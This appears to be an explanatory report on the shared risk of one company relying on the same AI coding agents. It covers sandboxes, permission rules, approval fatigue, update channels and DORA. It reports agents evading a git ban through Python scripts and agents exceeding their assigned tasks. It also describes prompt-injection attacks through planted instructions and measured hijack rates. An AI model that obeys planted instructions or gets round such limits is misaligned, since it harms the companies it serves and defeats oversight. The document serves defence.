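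### When sensible choices add up badly

Even if every company sensibly chooses the best agent, the industry could end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen in hiring, even without an attack or an outage.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, at some levels of accuracy each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

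Two separate lists can work better than a shared one because a strong candidate underrated on one may rank higher on the other. If a shared list wrongly puts that candidate near the bottom, both firms miss that person. This result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate list.

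The losses in these examples are small. In one, firms that share a list hire people worth about 4% less than they would with separate lists. In another, with three firms, the average value is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Sharing a list makes no difference in one standard model of ranking, and it can help in some cases.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a broader version of the model. If candidates never have negative value and each list is more likely to rank any two of them correctly than incorrectly, firms that choose for themselves get at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and lists there are. They call this result reassuring, though losing half would still be a lot.

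The result doesn't apply directly to coding agents, because two firms can't hire the same candidate but can both use equally good code. A closer parallel is the search for flaws in open-source software that many companies share. Suppose agent A finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a library, and agent B finds 50, including 25 that A misses. The companies find 60 flaws between them if they all use A, but 85 if some use B. Yet each company may prefer A because it finds more flaws in the company's own code.

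Each new customer also makes an attack on an agent slightly more profitable, which increases the risk to everyone who already uses it. A company's managers can weigh this effect when they choose agents for all their teams. No one chooses agents for a whole industry, though regulators can ask companies to consider how their choices affect others.

### What financial regulators ask

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology suppliers in general, so a coding agent can fall under it. Before a firm signs a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already has several such contracts with that supplier or closely connected suppliers. It must also weigh the costs and benefits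 of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and a tested plan for leaving any supplier of critical services, but it doesn't require a second supplier. A bank could therefore standardize on one coding agent if it could show how it would manage without the agent. That would be difficult if no one on staff could repair the payment system without the agent.

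The rules also require firms to examine subcontractors. This matters for coding agents because a firm may not be able to tell from the vendor's name who supplies the model (Anthropic, in Kiro's case) or the computers it runs on.

Individual firms can't easily see how many of their competitors depend on the same supplier. DORA therefore lets European authorities designate certain suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank used Claude Code or Codex through one of those clouds, the authorities would have directly overseen the cloud provider but not the company that developed the model.

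## How far do sandboxes and permission rules contain a shared failure?

Sandboxes and permission rules shrink an agent's reach, meaning everything it could read, change or destroy if it failed or someone hijacked it. Each failure then does less damage, even when every copy of the agent fails at once. Adding a second coding agent, by contrast, is meant to reduce how many of a company's agents fail together.

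In the earlier example, where a failure in every team costs $5 million, splitting the teams between two independent agents reduced the average yearly loss from $50,000 to $20,300. Limits that cut the cost of each failure by 60% would reduce the loss to $20,000 without a second agent. If the two agents' failures had a correlation of 0.42, splitting would reduce the loss only to about $32,800. The saving from these limits doesn't depend on how alike the agents are.

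### How a sandbox works

An agent's harness can run a command inside a sandbox, where the operating system blocks any attempt to open a forbidden file or connection. A permission rule applies before the command starts. The harness uses the command's text to determine whether to run it, ask the user or refuse.

A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by calling Git from a Python script. A sandbox would limit both scripts because it restricts what a running program can reach, regardless of the command's text.

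A file limit usually lets the agent change the project it is working on and little else. The sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex also make the agent's settings files inside the project read-only, because an agent that could edit them could give itself wider permissions for the next command.

A network limit forces commands to connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list. Anthropic warns that file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could read a login key and send it out if there were no network limit. Without the file limit, it could alter a startup file so that its code runs later, outside the sandbox, with full network access.

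A stricter design runs each task in a disposable environment, either a container, which has its own files but shares the core of the host's operating system, or a small virtual machine, which isolates the agent more strongly. The agent can install or break anything inside the environment, and the user deletes it afterwards.

Credentials need separate treatment because an agent has to use some of them, including a key to reach its own model. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that such keys must stay outside the space where the agent can move freely. In their design, a proxy adds the real key to a request after the request leaves the container. Claude Code has a similar option, which gives commands a placeholder and substitutes the real credential only in requests to approved destinations. Hiding the real key prevents its theft but not its misuse, since an agent that holds the placeholder for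 a key that can delete a database may still be able to send the deletion request.

### What leading agents restrict by default

Every team that keeps an agent's default settings has the same protection, if any. The table compares Claude Code, as documented in October 2026; Codex, as documented in June 2026 (OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*); and Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built. The last three rows for Claude Code apply once someone turns on its sandbox.

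| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's computer | Terok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for every task |
| What it encloses | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands that the model runs | The whole agent |
| What the agent can change | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | A copy of the project |
| What the agent can read | The whole computer, including files with credentials | Companies can make chosen files unreadable | Only what is in the container |
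| Network | No approved destinations at first | Off | Closed except for approved destinations |

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead, or tool servers on the same computer, which run with the developer's full access. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

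Claude Code relies by default on "auto mode" instead of a sandbox. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions before they run (Anthropic). Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Codex instead confines commands first and asks the user when one needs access beyond those limits.

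Other agents differ just as much in how they confine commands. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI can sandbox commands on Linux, macOS and Windows, while OpenCode had no sandbox and relied on permission rules. A company that added OpenCode to diversify would have to provide its own sandbox, or its second agent could reach more than its first.

Terok runs the ordinary Claude Code, Codex and Copilot clients inside its containers, so a company can put one boundary around agents from several vendors instead of setting up each vendor's sandbox. Each agent works on a local copy of the code, away from the main repository, and a person decides which changes to pass on. Vyskočil and colleagues treat the agent, anything it reads and any code it writes as untrusted, but trust the host computer and the container software. They have published no measurements of how many attacks Terok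 stops.

### Convenience and safety

The best-known figure for sandboxing comes from Anthropic's internal tests, in which Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, as reported by the software vendor TrueFoundry. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts could improve safety indirectly if developers read the remaining ones more carefully, and according to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic presented the sandbox partly as a way to keep developers from clicking through prompts inattentively.

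*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) measured how often coding agents carried out hostile instructions under four permission policies. The agents repaired code in five tasks, with the instructions placed in one of five locations, and the researchers ran each combination three times under each policy. With full authority, the agents carried out the attack in 47 of 75 runs. A general list of forbidden actions hardly helped (46 of 75), because the attacks used ordinary actions that weren't on the list. Allowing only the actions that the task required reduced the number to 33.

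Giving each agent its own limits helped most, leaving three successful attacks in 75 runs. The agent that ran the tests could read planted text in their output but could not change the source code. The agent that changed the source code lacked the other permissions. All three remaining attacks came through the AGENTS.md instruction file.

If all 200 teams in a company read such a text, these rates would mean about 125 successful attacks with full authority and eight with separate limits. With separate limits, the agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 under full authority, a gap small enough to be chance. Five tasks are too few to expect the same rates elsewhere, but the drop from 47 successful attacks to 3 is large enough to take seriously.

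The evidence for automated reviewers is mixed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned by the company, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the same models followed only 0.09% of the planted instructions, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to catch. The effect was clearer for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automated reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

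### Permission policies

A permission policy defines what an agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. Its main principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro had much more access than its task required because it was working with an engineer's unusually broad permissions.

OpenAI (2026) describes a fairly strict policy for its own engineers' use of Codex. Codex has to work inside the sandbox, except for certain read-only commands that rules let it run outside, for example to inspect server clusters. Rules can also block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Codex can reach expected network destinations without approval, but it needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't reach Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text.

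Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although the malware could still have used them within that hour. The hosted version of Codex goes further. It keeps the secrets a company gives it available while the machine installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

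Whoever proposes a change to a live production system shouldn't also be able to approve it. Anthropic promotes automated review for everyday work but still recommends that people check Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to production. Separate approval is more useful if the production system enforces it rather than the agent, because it then applies to every vendor's agent, to ordinary scripts and to people.

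Central settings keep individual teams from dropping these protections. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that users can't override and defaults that they can change during a session. A company can also set Claude Code to require the sandbox, to not start without it, and to block commands that fail inside the sandbox from being rerun outside it.

However, developers can loosen some of the limits a company sets centrally in Claude Code. The company's choice overrides the developer's for on/off settings, but their lists of folders and destinations are combined, so a developer can add entries unless the company locks the list. Anthropic notes that some lists can't be locked, including the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Developers have an everyday reason to add Docker, a widely used container tool, to that list because it doesn't work inside the sandbox.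 A broad exception for Docker would let the agent do anything Docker can do with the developer's full access.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts protect a company only if people read them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

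Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and might have been more careful with a real database.

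Automated review can fail in many teams at once, a risk that an average success rate doesn't show. If the same dangerous command reached all 200 teams, about 27 people would refuse it at the testers' rate, and any one of them could raise the alarm. The classifier would most likely stop the command in every team. But because every team would use the same classifier, a command that got past it once could get past it in many teams, with nobody looking at the prompts.

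Smaller studies also find that people stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear, and some reports had both problems. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

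*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from trust. A company that wants meaningful approvals should therefore ask for them rarely, and mainly for actions it couldn't undo.

### One agent's reach, before and after

Suppose a developer's laptop holds 12 projects, a token for publishing the company's packages and a cloud key that can delete the live database. While repairing a test in one project, the coding agent reads an instruction that an attacker planted and follows it. The table shows what the agent's commands could then do under three arrangements. In the third, the company has given the agent no access to the cloud key or the publishing token, even through a proxy.

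| What the hijacked agent could do | No limits | Claude Code's sandbox with default settings | Disposable container with few credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the other 11 projects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the other 11 projects | Yes | No | No |
| Read the token and the cloud key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send data out | To anyone | Only to approved destinations | Only to approved destinations |
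| Delete the live database | Yes | Only through an approved destination | No |
| Damage the current project | Yes | Yes | Only a copy |

The middle column describes shell commands that stay in the sandbox. The agent's file tools and connected tools could do more if their permission rules allowed it. A company can remove much of the remaining risk by making credential files and other projects unreadable, but it has to list them itself because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

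If the instruction reached all 200 teams and every laptop were set up like this one, attackers would hijack 200 agents under each arrangement. Without limits, the company would have to replace 400 credentials and check 2,400 project copies. With disposable containers, it could delete the 200 containers and discard any suspicious work in them.

### Controls for failures that reach every team

Sandboxes and permission rules reduce the damage from each failure, but they don't keep a bad update or package from reaching every team at once. To prevent that, a company has to control when its teams get new versions.

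#### Versions of the agent

By default, Claude Code's standard installer delivers each new release immediately. Anthropic also offers a "stable" channel, which is usually about a week behind and skips releases with major faults. A company can set the oldest and newest versions allowed to start, or block all updates and handle distribution itself. Codex checks for a new release at startup and asks the user whether to install it. *Codex CLI Release Channels and Version Management* (2026) reports that Codex has no built-in command to restore an earlier version, and that its maintainers closed a proposal for a setting to choose between channels.

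Holding every team on one version only delays the day they all change together. A staged rollout gives the new version to a few teams first, which CrowdStrike did not do in 2024. If ten of the 200 teams try each release, and a faulty release has a 20% chance per day of causing visible trouble in each team, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten notices it on the first day. If the fault is a subtle security weakness that each team has only a 0.5% chance per day of noticing, the chance that at least one of the ten finds it within a week is 30%.

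Controlling the version of the harness doesn't control the model or its servers, so it would not have prevented Anthropic's routing fault of 2025.

#### Packages

A list of approved network destinations is much weaker than a list of approved packages. If the sandbox allows npm's address, the agent can download anything on npm, including a malicious package that someone registered under a name a model invented. A company can instead run its own registry of packages it has checked and approve only that address. It then needs people to check new packages, and its teams have to wait for those checks.

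Companies also need to pin each package to an exact version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that SafeDep's researchers demonstrated in January 2026. A skill contains a script that installs a package without specifying a version. The package is harmless or doesn't exist yet when someone reviews the skill. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it the next time it runs, even though the skill hasn't changed. Even a perfect review of the skill would have missed the attack, but specifying an exact version would have blocked it.

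A waiting period holds back new package versions until others have had time to find malware in them. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day wait would therefore have stopped most of them. But ten attacks are a small sample, and *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that the numbers come from a time when most people did not wait, so they may not hold if everyone does.

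Few projects used a waiting period when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. By the end of April 2026, only 135 had set a waiting period, most often seven days. None of the 135 later dropped it completely, which suggests waiting caused little trouble.

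Some tools have since begun to delay updates by default. Dependabot now waits three days, except for security fixes, which it lets through at once. pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages, made a one-day wait the default in version 11, and that would have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions of Nx. The editor Visual Studio Code delays automatic extension updates by only two hours and exempts some publishers. A two-hour delay would not have blocked the tampered Claude Code extension, which stayed in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours.

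#### Stopping every agent

A company that discovers an attack on its agents needs a way to stop all of them. The harness must call the model for each step, so blocking the model's address on the company network or suspending the company's account should halt an agent soon after its current command finishes. Laptops outside the company network would require suspending the account. OpenAI restricts its engineers' Codex logins to one company workspace, which gives administrators a single place to act. A company that uses three different agents needs a separate way to stop each one.

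Vendors' own controls don't seem to provide this. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode in sessions that are already running, but the agent then continues in another mode. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting if its version is outside a permitted range, which helps if one release is bad.

After stopping the agents, the company still has to remove any malware they installed and revoke every credential they could reach. Revoking credentials is much faster if each agent has its own. If agents use their developers' passwords and keys, revoking those credentials locks out the people who have to respond.

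### What containment leaves open

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but the agent can still do harm inside those limits. For example, participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

Insecure code is the most important case because it leaves the sandbox when someone merges it into the main project. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still alter its code, whatever kind of sandbox the agent runs in. If the agent omits a permission check, the sandbox doesn't detect the flaw. The program later runs on the company's servers with its own permissions, not the agent's. Containment therefore gives almost no protection against flaws that one agent repeats in many programs, and the company has to rely on review and testing.

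Human review may weaken with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' changes had not become smaller. Fewer comments and a growing workload fit fatigue better than reviewers learning which agents deserved trust, though that is also possible. This also matters for Terok, which depends on a person to check the agent's work before it reaches the main repository.

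A sandbox setting that a company uses everywhere is a shared component. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatically approving sandboxed commands works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Suppose a company turns on Claude Code's sandbox for all 200 teams, but its standard Linux installation lacks bubblewrap, the program that isolates the commands. Unless the company has configured Claude Code not to start in that case, every team's commands run without a sandbox. A less obvious mistake is approving a broad destination such as github.com for everyone, which Anthropic warns can give an agent a way to send data out.

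In the earlier example, limits that cut the loss from each failure by 90% would reduce the average loss from $50,000 to $5,000 a year. If those limits failed one time in ten when the company needed them, the average would be $9,500 a year, and the worst case would still be $5 million. A company can test the limits by asking the agent to write a file outside the project and checking that it can't. It can also try new settings on a few teams first. OpenAI tests different Codex configurations by team, user group or environment while keeping a common baseline.

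Sandboxes have had weaknesses too. According to Anthropic's documentation, before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could override a user's decision not to let failed commands run outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.284, the network proxy connected to whatever address an approved domain name resolved to, even if that was the developer's own machine.

Different vendors' sandboxes also share parts. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all use macOS's built-in Seatbelt, and all three can use bubblewrap on Linux. A serious flaw in either could compromise several vendors' sandboxes at once, so a company that runs all three agents may have less variety in its sandboxes than in its models.

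Running the whole agent in a virtual machine adds a barrier that works differently from the agent's sandbox. A container also adds one, but it can weaken the sandbox inside it. In some containers, Claude Code's sandbox starts only with a setting that Anthropic says considerably weakens the sandbox. Anthropic recommends that setting only where the container already provides enough isolation.
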